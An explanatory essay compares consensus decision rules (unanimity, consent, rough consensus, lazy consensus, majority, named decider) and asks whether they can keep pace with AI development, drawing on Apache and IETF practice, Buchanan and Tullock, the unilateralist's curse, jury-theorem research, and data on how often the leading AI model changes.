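# Consensus in AI Development: Whether Agreement-Seeking Processes Can Keep Up With Fast Technical Work

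## What counts as seeking consensus in technical work

In consensus decision-making, a group settles a question by discussion. Members make proposals, others object, and discussion continues until every serious objection has been answered. This differs from voting, where a count settles the question, and from a decision by one responsible person. Engineers have worked this way for decades on Internet standards and open-source software. In AI development, some form of it appears in committees that write technical standards, open projects that train or connect models, public assemblies that advise on how a model should behave, and boards that review releases at AI laboratories.

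Discussion takes time and AI systems change quickly, so by the time a group reaches agreement, its decision may be about outdated technology. How serious this risk is depends a good deal on what "consensus" means, because people use the word for several quite different rules.

### One file format, ten teams, six rules

Ten engineering teams share a file format for logs. It stores times as plain text with no time zone, so readers in Oslo and Toronto interpret the same entry six hours apart. One team proposes storing each time as a whole number of seconds since a fixed moment in Coordinated Universal Time. Six teams, including the proposer, want the change. Two do not reply. One dislikes it because its engineers read logs by eye and cannot tell the time from a ten-digit number. The tenth team has devices in the field running old software that it cannot update until autumn. Those devices would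 misread every new time stamp, and nobody would notice at first.

Under *unanimity* every team must agree, so the change fails. It would fail even if the tenth team had no devices in the field, because the team that likes readable text is enough to stop it (and so, strictly, are the two that have not replied). Writers on management often mean unanimity when they write "consensus". Smith School of Business' *Decision-Making Models That Keep Teams Moving*, for example, makes several complaints about consensus, the first being that the most resistant person in the room gets a veto even without a good reason.

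Under the *consent rule*, a proposal passes unless someone gives a reasoned objection, and nobody has to prefer it. Sociocracy, a method of running organisations that began in the Netherlands, uses this rule. Members consider whether they can live with the proposal, and an objection counts only if it shows that the proposal would harm the organisation's aims or create an unsafe situation. Disliking long numbers is therefore not a valid objection, but the tenth team can object because its devices would misread every time stamp. The ten teams cannot adopt the draft as it stands, but they can repair it, for example by writing both the old text and the new number until autumn. That removes the tenth team's objection, and the change passes even though the team that reads logs by eye still dislikes it.

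The outcome can depend on who judges whether an objection is reasoned. The Apache Software Foundation, which hosts open-source software projects, uses a rule similar to the consent rule for changes to code. A proposal normally needs three votes in favour and none against. A vote against is a veto, which only the person who cast it can withdraw. The veto is valid only if that person gives a technical justification, such as a security hole or a loss of performance. Someone still has to decide whether a stated reason amounts to a justification, and that person has more power than the vote count suggests.

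The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the volunteer body that writes many of the Internet's technical standards, works by *rough consensus*. The group must address every objection but need not satisfy every objector, and the chair judges whether it has done so, as Resnick (2014) explains in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*. Suppose the tenth team rejects the repair because writing every time twice makes its files much larger. The other teams discuss this, accept that it is a real drawback, and conclude that the repair is worth having larger files until autumn. The chair can then declare rough consensus even though the tenth team is still unhappy. Under the consent rule, the same complaint would hold up the change if the group accepted it as a real harm. But if nobody had replied to the tenth team, the chair could not declare rough consensus, even with all nine other teams in favour.

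Under *lazy consensus*, silence during a fixed period counts as agreement. The proposing team writes to the shared mailing list that it will make the change in three days unless someone objects. Apache Airavata's guide, *Lazy Consensus*, gives 72 hours as the usual period in Apache Software Foundation projects, to allow for time zones and people's other work. DataLad's *Decision making process* sets a minimum of 96 hours and excludes questions of strategic direction. If the tenth team reads the message in time, it objects and the teams return to discussion, but if its one responsible engineer is on holiday, the change goes in and the devices start misreading logs.

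Under a *majority vote*, the draft passes that day without repairs because six of ten teams want it, and nobody has to answer the tenth team. Under a two-thirds rule, the draft fails if the threshold applies to all ten teams (six of ten) but passes if it applies only to votes cast (six of eight).

A *named decider* is a person or small body with the authority to settle a question after discussion. In the example, it might be the engineer who maintains the format. The teams could still try to persuade the engineer but could not block the decision, which could be to adopt the draft, adopt the repaired version or change nothing. The Smith School of Business describes a stricter variant, the advice process, in which the decider must consult experts and the people the decision would significantly affect, but needs nobody's permission.

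A group can reasonably be said to seek consensus if it must answer a reasoned objection before it acts. Unanimity meets this test because an objector who gets no answer can block the decision. The consent rule and rough consensus meet it too. Majority votes and decisions by a named person do not, even when they follow a long and honest discussion. Lazy consensus is harder to classify. The group must answer an objection that arrives in time, but if nobody objects, it cannot tell whether the other teams agreed, did not care or had not seen the proposal.

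### Taking part, giving reasons, closing the question

Broad participation and careful discussion don't determine the rule a group uses to make its final decision, though people tend to call a process consensual because it has one or the other. The ten teams could invite their customers to comment, or they could leave the tenth team off the mailing list. They could exchange written arguments for a month or raise hands for ten minutes. In any of these cases, they could still decide by unanimity, by majority or by leaving it to the maintainer.

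Apache projects visibly separate these choices. Anyone may give an opinion in an email thread labelled as discussion, and a formal vote starts in a new thread. Only members of the project's management committee have binding votes, though projects encourage everyone else to cast advisory votes. Procedural questions need a simple majority, code changes follow the veto rule, and publishing a release needs at least three binding votes in favour and more in favour than against.

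Members can also vote in ways that show how strongly they feel. The Apache Software Foundation allows fractional votes and describes −0.9 as meaning "I really don't like this, but I'm not going to stand in the way", though only whole-number votes are binding on a release. Some software teams vote with their fingers, where a fist blocks the proposal and five fingers show enthusiasm, and then ask anyone who showed a low number to explain. Polls like these are useful mainly for finding objections.

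The methods have different origins, and the people who developed them had different concerns. Quakers, members of the Religious Society of Friends, have conducted their business without votes since the seventeenth century. A clerk listens to the meeting, drafts a minute stating the conclusion it seems to have reached, and reads the minute back for acceptance or correction. An IETF chair does something similar, and Resnick credits Michael Sheeran's 1983 book on Quaker decisions, *Beyond Majority Rule*, for part of his thinking. That is evidence of how Resnick came to explain the rule in 2014, but it doesn't show that Internet engineers took the rule from Quakers, and they were already using the phrase "rough consensus" in 1992. The Apache Software Foundation's *How Apache Projects Use Consensus* traces Apache's practice to face-to-face meetings, where a moderator asks the room whether it has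 reached consensus and silence means yes. Silence is much harder to interpret on a mailing list, so projects added a deadline and a vote with three values.

Participatory design, a set of methods for involving the people affected by a technology in its design, began with Scandinavian workplace projects in the 1970s and 1980s. Employers were bringing in computer systems that workers had no say over, and researchers sided with the unions. In Norway, the computer scientist Kristen Nygaard worked with the Iron and Metal Workers' Union from the early 1970s. In the UTOPIA project of the early 1980s, Swedish and Danish researchers and graphic workers tested mock-ups of page-layout tools before any software existed. The concern was who took part in the design. Participatory design itself has no decision rule, and workers can help design a system that their employer then declines to buy.

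Deliberative democracy is a strand of political theory that took shape in the 1980s, mainly through the work of Jürgen Habermas and Joshua Cohen. Its central claim is that a decision is legitimate when it results from a free exchange of reasons among equals. Deliberation is the exchange of reasons before a decision, whatever rule is used to make it. In Cohen's account, even ideal deliberation may fail to produce agreement, and then the participants vote.

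### The default

Suppose the ten teams argue for a month and reach no decision. The format stays as it was, the logs stay ambiguous, and Oslo and Toronto go on disagreeing about when things happened. The *default* is what happens if a group reaches no decision, and some members usually like it better than others do. Here it suits the tenth team and the team that reads logs by eye, which get what they want for as long as the group stays undecided. A rule that makes change hard to approve therefore favors keeping things as they are, even if it looks fair.

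When a group can't agree, keeping things as they are is only one possible default. At Apache, a failed code change "simply languishes as an open issue" unless its proposer withdraws it or revises and resubmits it. If the six teams in favour lose patience and start writing numbers on their own, the result is two incompatible formats, probably the worst outcome for everybody. Under lazy consensus, the change goes in unless somebody objects. A group can also choose its default beforehand. The teams could agree in March that text time stamps lapse on 1 October unless they decide otherwise, and delay would then work against the objectors.

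Defaults can do much more harm than leaving a log file untidy. A short management article from the Smith School of Business opens its case against consensus with Healthcare.gov, the United States government's health insurance site, which crashed within hours of its launch in 2013. Several agencies and more than 55 contractors worked on the site and debated architecture and security protocols for months, but no single person or team could override an objection or delay the launch. The launch went ahead by default, though the site could handle only a fraction of the expected traffic. Fewer than 27,000 people enrolled through it in the first month. I would not rely on the article to show that consensus-seeking caused the failure, because a project can have nobody in charge without requiring people to answer each other's objections.

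### Decisions a group can take back

The harm from a wrong decision depends on whether the group can undo it. If the ten teams add an optional field to the format and regret it, they can drop it the following week. Replacing text with numbers is harder to undo once every team has a year of logs in the new form. Converting the old archive is the hardest to undo, because whoever does it has to guess the time zone of each old entry, and nobody can check the guesses once the originals are gone.

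When a decision is easy to undo, a group can act first and listen to objections afterwards. The Smith School of Business recommends lazy consensus for such low-stakes decisions, but warns that using it too broadly breeds cynicism. The source text of the Apache Software Foundation's *How Apache Projects Use Consensus* describes some projects that go further, where programmers make routine changes without waiting and remove them if someone objects. Objectors still get an answer, but only after the change has been made.

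An Apache committee votes on important decisions that are hard to reverse, such as releases. One qualified voter can veto a code change, but nobody can veto a release, even though a code change is easier to undo than a release people have already downloaded. This is probably because the code in a release has already been open to veto piece by piece, and because a single holdout could otherwise keep security fixes from every user. According to the Apache Software Foundation, projects generally cancel a release vote if someone finds a serious problem, and a named release manager usually has the final say.

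Reversible decisions also become harder to undo over time. The time stamp change is easy to undo on the day the teams make it but very hard two years later, when other software depends on it. A group that plans to "try it and see" needs to check the results while it can still undo the change.

### How fast is "fast-moving"?

One usable yardstick is how long each language model keeps the highest score, which the research organisation Epoch AI counted in 2026. Epoch combines results from more than 50 benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 held the top score for 352 days from March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it on 29 February 2024 and was the first of 17 models to take the lead by June 2026. Those 17 models stayed at the top for a median of about seven weeks, and the longest stay, by OpenAI's o1, was 98 days.

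Epoch treats any rise in the estimated score as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error, and notes that several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes. It also recalculates old scores as it adds tests. The seven-week figure is therefore rough and probably somewhat too short.

Epoch's later notes list new leaders but don't update the median. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) put GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched on 3 September 2026, in the lead with 166, against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. By 23 October Claude Opus 5.5 had tied Astra at 169, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). By mid-November two models shared the top again, and judging by the title of *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), they were the successors of Fable 5.1 and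 Astra. If a tie counts as a change, the lead changed at least twice in about eleven weeks, which is close to the earlier pace.

Other measures run faster:

- On the Intelligence Index of the firm Artificial Analysis, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon displaced Claude Opus 5.5 in late October, according to t3n's *Anthropic legt nach* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 had passed it by mid-November, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported, so its lead lasted two or three weeks.
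- Models in use have a half-life of about six weeks in data from the web-hosting company Vercel, which Cawley (2026), in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release*, reported. The data come from Vercel's own customers, who may well switch sooner than most.
- Anthropic and OpenAI released 14 flagship models between them in the first 265 days of 2026, one every 19 days, by the count in 新智元's *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), a Chinese press article. Many of those releases did not need to take the lead to be counted.

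Epoch's figure of seven weeks between changes in the leading model is better for comparing processes, because it covers more than two years and has a stated method. Sixteen 72-hour lazy consensus periods fit into seven weeks. The leading model would change about seven times while a committee took a year to agree.

Whether that matters depends on the decision. The ten teams' time stamps will work equally well whichever model is leading. A list of tests a laboratory must run before a release is more likely to become outdated, because the next model may already pass all of them.

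## What agreement costs and when it prevents mistakes

Waiting for agreement takes time, but it protects a group's members from decisions that would hurt them. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock modeled this tradeoff in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). Their subject was constitutions, but the model fits any group that has to choose a decision rule before it knows which questions will come up.

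### Two costs that move in opposite directions

Buchanan and Tullock's chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* (1962) models what one member of a group of N people can expect to lose if K of them must agree before the group acts. The loss has two parts. The *external cost* is the harm the member suffers from other people's decisions. It is largest when any one person may act for the whole group, and it falls as K rises, reaching zero when K equals N because nobody agrees to a decision that hurts them. The *decision cost* is the time and effort the member spends reaching agreement, which rises with K. The best rule for this member is the K that minimizes the sum of the two costs.

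In Buchanan and Tullock's example of K = 1, any resident of a town can order street repairs, and everyone pays for them through the property tax. A resident who orders a repair gets most of the benefit but pays a small part of the bill, so the town repairs far too many streets. They distinguish this from a town where one commissioner decides about all repairs. The commissioner may decide badly, but the average taxpayer loses less because only one person is ordering repairs.

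Near unanimity, decision costs climb steeply because every member becomes indispensable. If a proposal needs 15 votes out of 20 and one member makes exorbitant demands, the others can seek another member's vote. Under unanimity they can't, and a holdout can try to capture the whole gain from the agreement. Buchanan and Tullock give an example from land-use law in their chapter *The Costs of Decision-Making*. In some American towns, the owners of neighbouring property can stop a change of use only if 20% of them protest. A stubborn owner will hesitate to refuse compensation, since the protest may fall short and leave the owner with nothing.

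How many members should have to agree depends on what the group is deciding. Buchanan and Tullock expect people to want something close to unanimity for decisions that could take away a member's property or rights, and to accept much less for everyday public services. They find nothing special about a simple majority. They argue in *The Rule of Unanimity* that a rational person would always choose unanimity if reaching agreement cost nothing. If only decision costs mattered, the best rule would be dictatorship.

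The zero at K = N covers only harm that the group does by acting, not harm that continues while the group fails to agree. For example, a factory's smoke keeps dirtying the neighbours' laundry while they have no rule about it. Buchanan and Tullock count this harm separately, as the cost of leaving the matter in private hands, and for some activities they find that group action is worthwhile only over a middle range of K. Below that range, members expect more harm from the group's decisions than from the smoke, and above it, bargaining costs more than the smoke does. They also assume that members can't predict which side they will be on in later votes, which poorly describes a committee where the same large companies want the same things every year.

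### Twenty members and one draft

Suppose a committee of 20 votes on a draft, and each member independently accepts it with probability 0.9. The chance that all 20 accept is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If the committee writes a new draft after each rejection and votes again with the same odds, it needs about 8.2 rounds on average. If only 18 votes are required, a draft passes 68% of the time and the committee needs about 1.5 rounds on average. At two weeks a round, unanimity takes about 16 weeks and the 18-vote rule takes about 3. At the pace Epoch AI counted, the leading language model would change twice during the longer wait.

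To find the best rule, the committee also needs to estimate how much time members lose when they are overruled. Suppose each round takes every member one working day, or 20 days for the whole committee, and each member who has to live with a draft they rejected loses another 20 days adapting to it. The table gives the total days under several rules, first with these figures and then for a more damaging decision in which each overruled member loses 200 days.

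| Members who must accept | Expected wait | Members overruled, on average | Total cost at 20 days each | Total cost at 200 days each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16.5 weeks | 0 | 165 days | 165 days |
| 19 | 5.1 weeks | 0.7 | 65 days | 189 days |
| 18 | 3.0 weeks | 1.2 | 54 days | 278 days |
| 17 | 2.3 weeks | 1.6 | 56 days | 349 days |
| 11 | 2.0 weeks | 2.0 | 60 days | 420 days |

If an overruled member loses 20 days, requiring 18 of 20 members to agree results in the least lost time overall, though requiring 17 is nearly as good and a simple majority adds only six days. If an overruled member loses more than about 165 days, unanimity is the best rule, so it is best at 200 days. The 20-day and 200-day figures are invented, but with any figures, the largest single saving in the time needed to reach agreement comes from lowering the requirement from 20 members to 19, because one person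 can then no longer block a decision.

Group size matters much more under unanimity than under a rule that asks for about nine members in ten:

| Group | All accept a draft | Expected wait for everyone | Expected wait for about nine in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 members | 59% | 3.4 weeks | 2.2 weeks (4 of 5) |
| 20 members | 12% | 16.5 weeks | 3.0 weeks (18 of 20) |
| 100 members | 0.003% | about 1,440 years | 3.4 weeks (90 of 100) |

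Buchanan and Tullock drew the same contrast with two curves showing the effort of reaching agreement. One curve is for groups of growing size that must all agree, and the other is for a growing share of a group of fixed size. The first rises much faster. They concluded that people should settle a matter in the smallest group that includes most of those it affects. A majority takes 51 people in a town of 100 voters and 501 in a town of 1,000, so a stricter rule is more practical in the smaller town.

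### Why real groups don't take 1,440 years

The committee in the example discards each rejected draft and starts again with the same odds, but real committees ask the objectors what is wrong and change the text. If each revision halves the chance that a member refuses, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, 20 members reach unanimity in about 2.7 rounds, or five and a half weeks. A hundred members need about five rounds, or ten weeks. Most of the time in the first calculation therefore came from assuming that nobody learns from a refusal. However, a change that satisfies one objector may lose the support of someone who liked the original.

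The members' views aren't independent either, because people who work in the same field and read the same draft tend to notice the same faults. If they all judged it identically, a group of any size would accept it 90% of the time.

Juries are a rough check on this, because American criminal juries usually have to be unanimous. If twelve jurors each accepted a verdict independently with probability 0.9, they would all agree only 28% of the time. Yet in *A Jury of One*, which used data from nearly 3,500 jurors, Waters and Hans report that only about 6% of criminal juries fail to reach a verdict. Jurors hear the same evidence, can talk and vote again, and sometimes give in. Waters and Hans also looked at how many dissenters win the others over, hang the jury or simply conform. Only the first two groups use the protection that unanimity is meant to give.

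Correlation between rounds, by contrast, makes agreement harder. A member who rejects the first draft on principle will reject the fifth as well. If each member has a 1% chance of being immovable, a group of 20 has an 18% chance of including at least one such person, and a group of 100 has a 63% chance. Under a unanimity rule those groups never agree, so an average time to agreement is meaningless for them, and the outcome depends on what happens by default when there is no agreement.

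### When any one person can act

Groups also make mistakes when nobody's interests conflict. Suppose 20 researchers each know how to make something dangerous, and each decides independently whether to publish it. Publishing would do more harm than good, but each researcher has a 5% chance of misjudging this. The chance that all 20 judge correctly is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so there is about a 64% chance that somebody publishes.

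In *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this the *unilateralist's curse*. In their model, an action has the same true value V for everyone, which is negative if the action is harmful. Each of N people estimates this value as V plus a random error and acts if the estimate is positive. If F is the cumulative distribution function of the errors, the chance that at least one person acts is 1 − F(−V)^N. With normally distributed errors of standard deviation 1 and a true value of −1, each person has about a 16% chance of acting wrongly. The chance that at least one person does so is about 50% with four people and 97% with 20. Unlike in the street-repair town, nobody in the model is selfish, and nobody is biased towards acting. The harmful action happens because the most optimistic person decides for everyone, and in a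 larger group that person's estimate tends to be further above the true value.

Their historical example is Thomas Austin, a grazier who had a dozen or two European rabbits shipped to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have introduced rabbits but hadn't. The animals multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

If a second person must agree before anyone acts, the 64% chance of a mistaken action falls to 26%, and requiring a third lowers it to under 8%. A majority vote among the 20 researchers goes wrong only if at least 11 of them make the same mistake, which happens about once in two billion votes if their errors are independent. Bostrom and colleagues simulated several remedies for a group of five and found that a majority vote did almost as well as people who knew the true value would. Letting only the tallest person decide also did well because it removes the bias towards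 the most optimistic member, although it doesn't protect against the tallest person's own errors.

Even if the researchers can't contact each other, each can consider that their own decision only matters when everybody else has decided against publishing, and ask for stronger evidence before acting. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the thresholds for a case where the true value and the errors in estimating it both have a standard deviation of 1. In a group of two, each person should act only if their estimate is above 0.54, and in a group of four, only if it is above 1.

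Requiring unanimity creates the opposite problem, because one mistaken person can block a good act. Suppose 20 people must all approve a good act, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful. Someone will block it 64% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse, and give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of five permanent members can veto a resolution. If 18 approvals are enough, a good act fails only when at least three people make the mistake, which happens less than 8% of the time. In this model, requiring 18 approvals is almost as safe as unanimity against harmful acts, since 18 people would have to misjudge the same one. A group might still prefer unanimity if it can approve a blocked act later but could never undo a harmful one.

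This applies to real decisions only to the extent that members want the same outcome and make independent errors. Some Security Council vetoes come from national interest and would stand even if the other countries shared all their information. Twenty researchers who all rely on the same mistaken paper won't correct each other by voting.

Bostrom and colleagues also raise a historical objection to their own advice. Much scientific and political progress began with someone who ignored their contemporaries. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret history of American decisions in Vietnam, though most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. A critical forum essay, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, makes this record its main argument. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures,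 and that earlier societies may have been so deferential that rash individuals brought them closer to the right amount of independent action. Both replies are plausible, but Bostrom and colleagues support neither with a count of cases, so their advice is strongest for acts that a group cannot reverse.

A group can agree to pause risky work while it discusses the dangers. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists stopped work on recombinant DNA, the joining of genetic material from different organisms, until they could do so. The pause lasted more than half a year, until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where they agreed on guidelines for continuing. During that time, no single optimistic laboratory decided the matter for everyone.

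### Majorities, and voters who think ahead

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, showed why a majority vote protects against individual error. His jury theorem assumes that there are two options, that one of them is factually correct, that each voter picks the correct one with the same probability above one half, and that the voters' errors are independent. Under these assumptions, the majority of a larger (odd-numbered) group is more likely to be right, and the probability approaches certainty as the group grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of five is right 68% of the time, of 21 about 83%, and of 101 about 98%. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, the majority becomes less likely to be right as the group grows.

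Independence is the weakest of the assumptions. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, argue that it conflicts with the assumption that voters are competent. Voters who see the same evidence make the same mistakes. Looking only at cases with the same shared evidence removes that dependence, but when that evidence is misleading, the typical voter is right less than half the time. If the evidence misleads voters on one question in ten, the majority in a very large group is right on about 90% of questions, and adding more voters doesn't help. Dietrich and Spiekermann reject the conclusion that huge groups are infallible but keep the more modest one that larger groups are more reliable.

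Full agreement can even be a warning. The Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, acquitted a defendant if every judge voted to convict. *When Consensus Acquits* examines this rule by considering judges who may have been bribed or frightened. Honest judges with independent evidence would usually include a dissenter or two, so it is hard to tell whether a unanimous conviction came from honest judges or from ones who were bribed or frightened.

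Condorcet also assumed that people vote for what they believe. In *Convicting the Innocent* (1998), Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer asked what a jury does if each juror considers when their vote would change the verdict. Each of twelve jurors gets one private piece of evidence, which points to the truth with probability p. They vote once, without discussing the evidence, and the defendant goes free unless all twelve vote to convict.

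When conviction must be unanimous, a juror whose own evidence points to innocence changes the result only if the other eleven vote to convict. If those eleven are voting on their evidence, eleven pieces of evidence point to guilt and one to innocence, so the juror should conclude the defendant is guilty and vote to convict. But the same reasoning applies to every juror, and if they all followed it, their votes would no longer reflect their evidence. In equilibrium, a juror with evidence of innocence votes to convict some of the time, with a probability that leaves them indifferent between the two votes.

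Suppose that guilt and innocence are equally likely before jurors see any evidence, each juror's evidence is right 80% of the time, and jurors want to convict only if they are at least 90% sure. In the model, if a twelve-person jury must be unanimous to convict, jurors with evidence of innocence vote to convict 58% of the time. The jury convicts an innocent defendant in about 1 case in 144 and acquits a guilty one in nearly two cases in three. If seven votes were enough, jurors would have no reason to vote against their evidence, and the jury would convict an innocent defendant in about 1 case in 256 and acquit a guilty one in about 1 case in 50. In this example, unanimity produces more of both errors, although it is supposed to protect the innocent. As the jury grows, the chance of convicting an innocent defendant rises to about 1 in 119 under unanimity but approaches zero under majority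 rule.

Consensus-seeking groups nearly always talk before they decide, but the result depends heavily on the assumption that jurors cannot talk. Peter Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) analyzes juries that can communicate before voting or end in a mistrial when they disagree. Under fairly general conditions, these jurors do best by voting honestly, and unanimity produces fewer errors than any other rule. But jurors who want different outcomes have a reason to slant what they tell each other, and Coughlan's result no longer follows.

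For *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), Serena Guarnaschelli, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey put people in groups of three or six and varied the voting rule and whether the group deliberated first. Under unanimity, many participants voted for "conviction" against their own evidence, as Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model predicts. Contrary to the model, however, the groups made fewer wrong convictions under unanimity than under majority rule.

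### Twelve jurors under three rules

In 1972, the United States Supreme Court allowed states to convict people without a unanimous jury. Critics feared that jurors would stop listening to the minority once they had enough votes. Reid Hastie, Steven Penrod and Nancy Pennington tested this in *Inside the Jury* (1983). They formed 69 mock juries of twelve from people in the jury pools of Massachusetts courts. Every jury watched the same three-hour film of a re-enacted murder trial and could choose among verdicts from first-degree murder to not guilty. To reach a verdict, a third of the juries had to be unanimous, a third needed ten votes and a third needed eight.

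The unanimous juries deliberated for roughly two and a quarter hours on average, the ten-vote juries for an hour and three quarters, and the eight-vote juries for an hour and a quarter. Unanimity took almost twice as long as the eight-vote rule. If each juror accepted independently with probability 0.9, it would take about three and a half times as long. Full agreement therefore added much less time than this simple model implies, at least for strangers who had a single evening's task, no text to negotiate and no reason to bargain.

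According to a summary of jury research by the law firm Proskauer, juries that don't need unanimity tend to start from the verdicts people favour, stop when they have enough votes, and may pay less attention to minority arguments. Juries that must be unanimous spend more time evaluating the evidence, and their members report more confidence that they reached the right verdict. That confidence is weak evidence of accuracy, since people may feel surer just because they talked for longer. According to the same summary, the position most jurors held before deliberation becomes the verdict in about 90% of trials. The extra discussion can therefore change the outcome in only a small share of cases, though these may include the ones where the first majority was wrong.

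*Judging the Jury Vote* (Chen, 2002) quotes Feddersen, who was more sceptical, as finding that unanimity "doesn't promote discussion as well as some people have thought". His argument is about the incentive to share information, while the mock juries mainly show that people keep talking when they need every vote. Both can be true if some of that talk is pressure on the last dissenter.

### The managerial case against consensus

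Rosenthal and Zuckerman (2026) argue in the *Harvard Business Review* article *Decision-Making by Consensus Doesn't Work in the AI Era* that companies now succeed or fail by how quickly they notice signals, decide and act. In their view, consensus slows decisions, and it distorts information because each layer of an organisation filters the information before passing it on. They propose "Autonomous Scrums", small teams with the authority to decide, and a framework called OVIS, in which one person owns a decision, a few may veto or influence it, and others support it.

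The article's abstract contains no measurements, such as a comparison of companies that do and don't use consensus, or the rate at which fast decisions turn out to be wrong. The claim about speed is still plausible. In the example with 20 members, suppose one member owns the draft and two others may veto it. If each of the two accepts with probability 0.9, the draft passes 81% of the time and takes about two and a half weeks on average, against 16 under unanimity. The owner can still ask the other 17 for their opinions during those weeks, so nearly all the time saved comes from removing their vetoes rather than from cutting discussion.

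Rosenthal and Zuckerman therefore object mostly to vetoes, and only partly even to those, since OVIS keeps a few. It also keeps people whose role is to influence the owner, so their argument doesn't require giving up deliberation. A company that used their article as a reason to stop asking people would lose information and save very little time. But their framework does remove the protection of the 17, who can now lose from a decision they opposed. Buchanan and Tullock's sum is the right test of that trade, and the result depends on how much the 17 stand to lose.

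The criticism that consensus filters out information is weaker. Information is filtered as it passes through an organisation's layers, and this happens just as easily when one person at the top decides. Engineers' objections to launching the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 never reached the officials who gave the final approval, and those officials had not been waiting for everyone to agree. A rule that makes a group answer its objectors may even help, if they include the people with the worrying information.

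Other advice to managers is more moderate. *Consensus is powerful in tiny groups, unproductive in large groups*, an essay based on a practitioner's own experience, puts the limit at about six people. It recommends consensus among two or three, arguing that a single decider makes worse decisions because important questions need more debate. The worked example happens to give a similar limit, since the chance of accepting a first draft falls from 53% in a group of six to 48% in a group of seven, although this depends on the assumed 0.9 chance that each member accepts. McKinsey's *Six traps that sabotage your team’s decision making* recommends robust debate for large, unfamiliar choices and delegation for small, familiar ones.

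Rosenthal and Zuckerman's two proposals also carry different risks. In the earlier example, a single owner has a 5% chance of misjudging a harmful act, and giving two people vetoes lowers that chance. Autonomous teams are similarly safe as long as each decides only about its own work. But if any of 20 teams can connect an AI system to the same customer database, there is a 64% chance that at least one will misjudge a harmful connection and make it, as with the 20 researchers. The company can easily reduce this risk by naming one owner for the database.

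## Internet standards and the rule of rough consensus

The IETF cannot set a voting threshold, such as 18 votes out of 20, because it has no members, unlike the European standards bodies, where national members vote. Anyone may join the mailing list of an IETF working group, the kind of committee that writes a standard, so nobody could say on a given day who would have a vote. The group therefore works by rough consensus, and its chair judges whether the group has reached it.

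Resnick explained the reasoning in RFC 7282 (RFCs, or "requests for comments," are the IETF's numbered publications). This informational document describes how a chair ought to think but does not change the IETF's formal procedures, so a chair who departs from it has not necessarily broken a rule.

### From a draft to the chair's call

Anyone may write a draft. If the working group adopts it, the group takes control of the text and debates it, sometimes in meetings but mainly on the mailing list, where final decisions are supposed to be made.

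The way a chair asks for opinions affects how long a group takes to reach rough consensus. In one of Resnick's examples, a chair asks whether everyone is OK with format A, and several people object. The chair tries format B, gets more objections, and concludes that the group is deadlocked. If the chair instead asks whether anyone cannot live with format A, people who merely prefer B mostly keep quiet, and those who think A can't work explain why. The group then either changes the text or persuades the objectors that the drawback is tolerable.

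Some arguments end before the group has answered the objections. A tired objector may tell the others to do what they want, but the group still has to deal with the objection. Or two people may agree to stop objecting to each other's proposals so that both go in, which leaves two unanswered faults in the draft.

In a meeting, the chair may ask each side to hum and use the result to decide where to start the discussion. If format A gets the louder hum, the chair can ask its opponents to explain what is wrong with it. A may also be the better starting point if it gets a few loud hums and B gets many half-hearted ones, because the people humming for B may have no real objection to A. A show of hands would give similar information, but it suggests that the numbers matter. However, some people hum louder than others, and the order of the questions affects the result. Some evenly split groups have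 flipped a coin to choose which proposal to discuss first, but they would still have rejected the winner if it had a fatal flaw.

Suppose an objector says that protocol Y is simpler than protocol X, the group's choice. The others agree that Y is more elegant, but they already have a lot of working code similar to X and fear that an untested Y would not work reliably between different manufacturers' products, so they keep X. The group has *addressed* the objection without *accommodating* it. Before declaring rough consensus, the chair must be satisfied that the group understood the objection, that it considered what would happen if it changed nothing, and that X still meets the technical requirements. The chair must also give the objector a reasoned explanation.

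An objector who thinks the chair is wrong can appeal to the chair, then to the area directors who supervise the working group, then to all the area directors sitting as the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), and then to the Internet Architecture Board (IAB). Separately, the whole IETF gets a last chance to comment on each draft, and the IESG decides whether to publish it.

### A hundred against five

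Resnick argues that a hundred people for a proposal and five against may not be rough consensus. Suppose a few participants warn that a protocol will congest the network because it has no way to slow down, and nobody replies. A hundred people then write that the document is ready. There is still no rough consensus, because none of the hundred messages addresses congestion. Condorcet's argument for large majorities doesn't help, since people who have not thought about congestion provide no independent evidence about it.

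Resnick also claims that five people for and a hundred against may still be rough consensus. In his example, half a dozen experts do all the work in a small group. One wants to replace a well-understood algorithm with an elegant new one that runs especially well on his company's hardware. The others explain why they prefer the proven algorithm, and the chair finds rough consensus to keep it. The objector then recruits a hundred people, many from his company's sales and marketing departments, to write in support of the new algorithm. The chair asks each of them for more information and gets no answers. Resnick says the chair may go ahead with the proven algorithm, though he admits that an appeals body would find such a case incredibly difficult to sort out.

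This rule protects a group from vote stuffing, but it gives the chair a lot of power, because the chair decides which messages contain informed reasons. If one of the hundred newcomers raises a real technical problem, the group still has to address it, even if that person never writes again.

Older IETF guidelines treated rough consensus more like a matter of counting. The 1994 version equated it with the "dominant view" of the group, and its successor added that 51% does not qualify and 99% is better than rough. Resnick, by contrast, rejects the idea that percentages can determine consensus.

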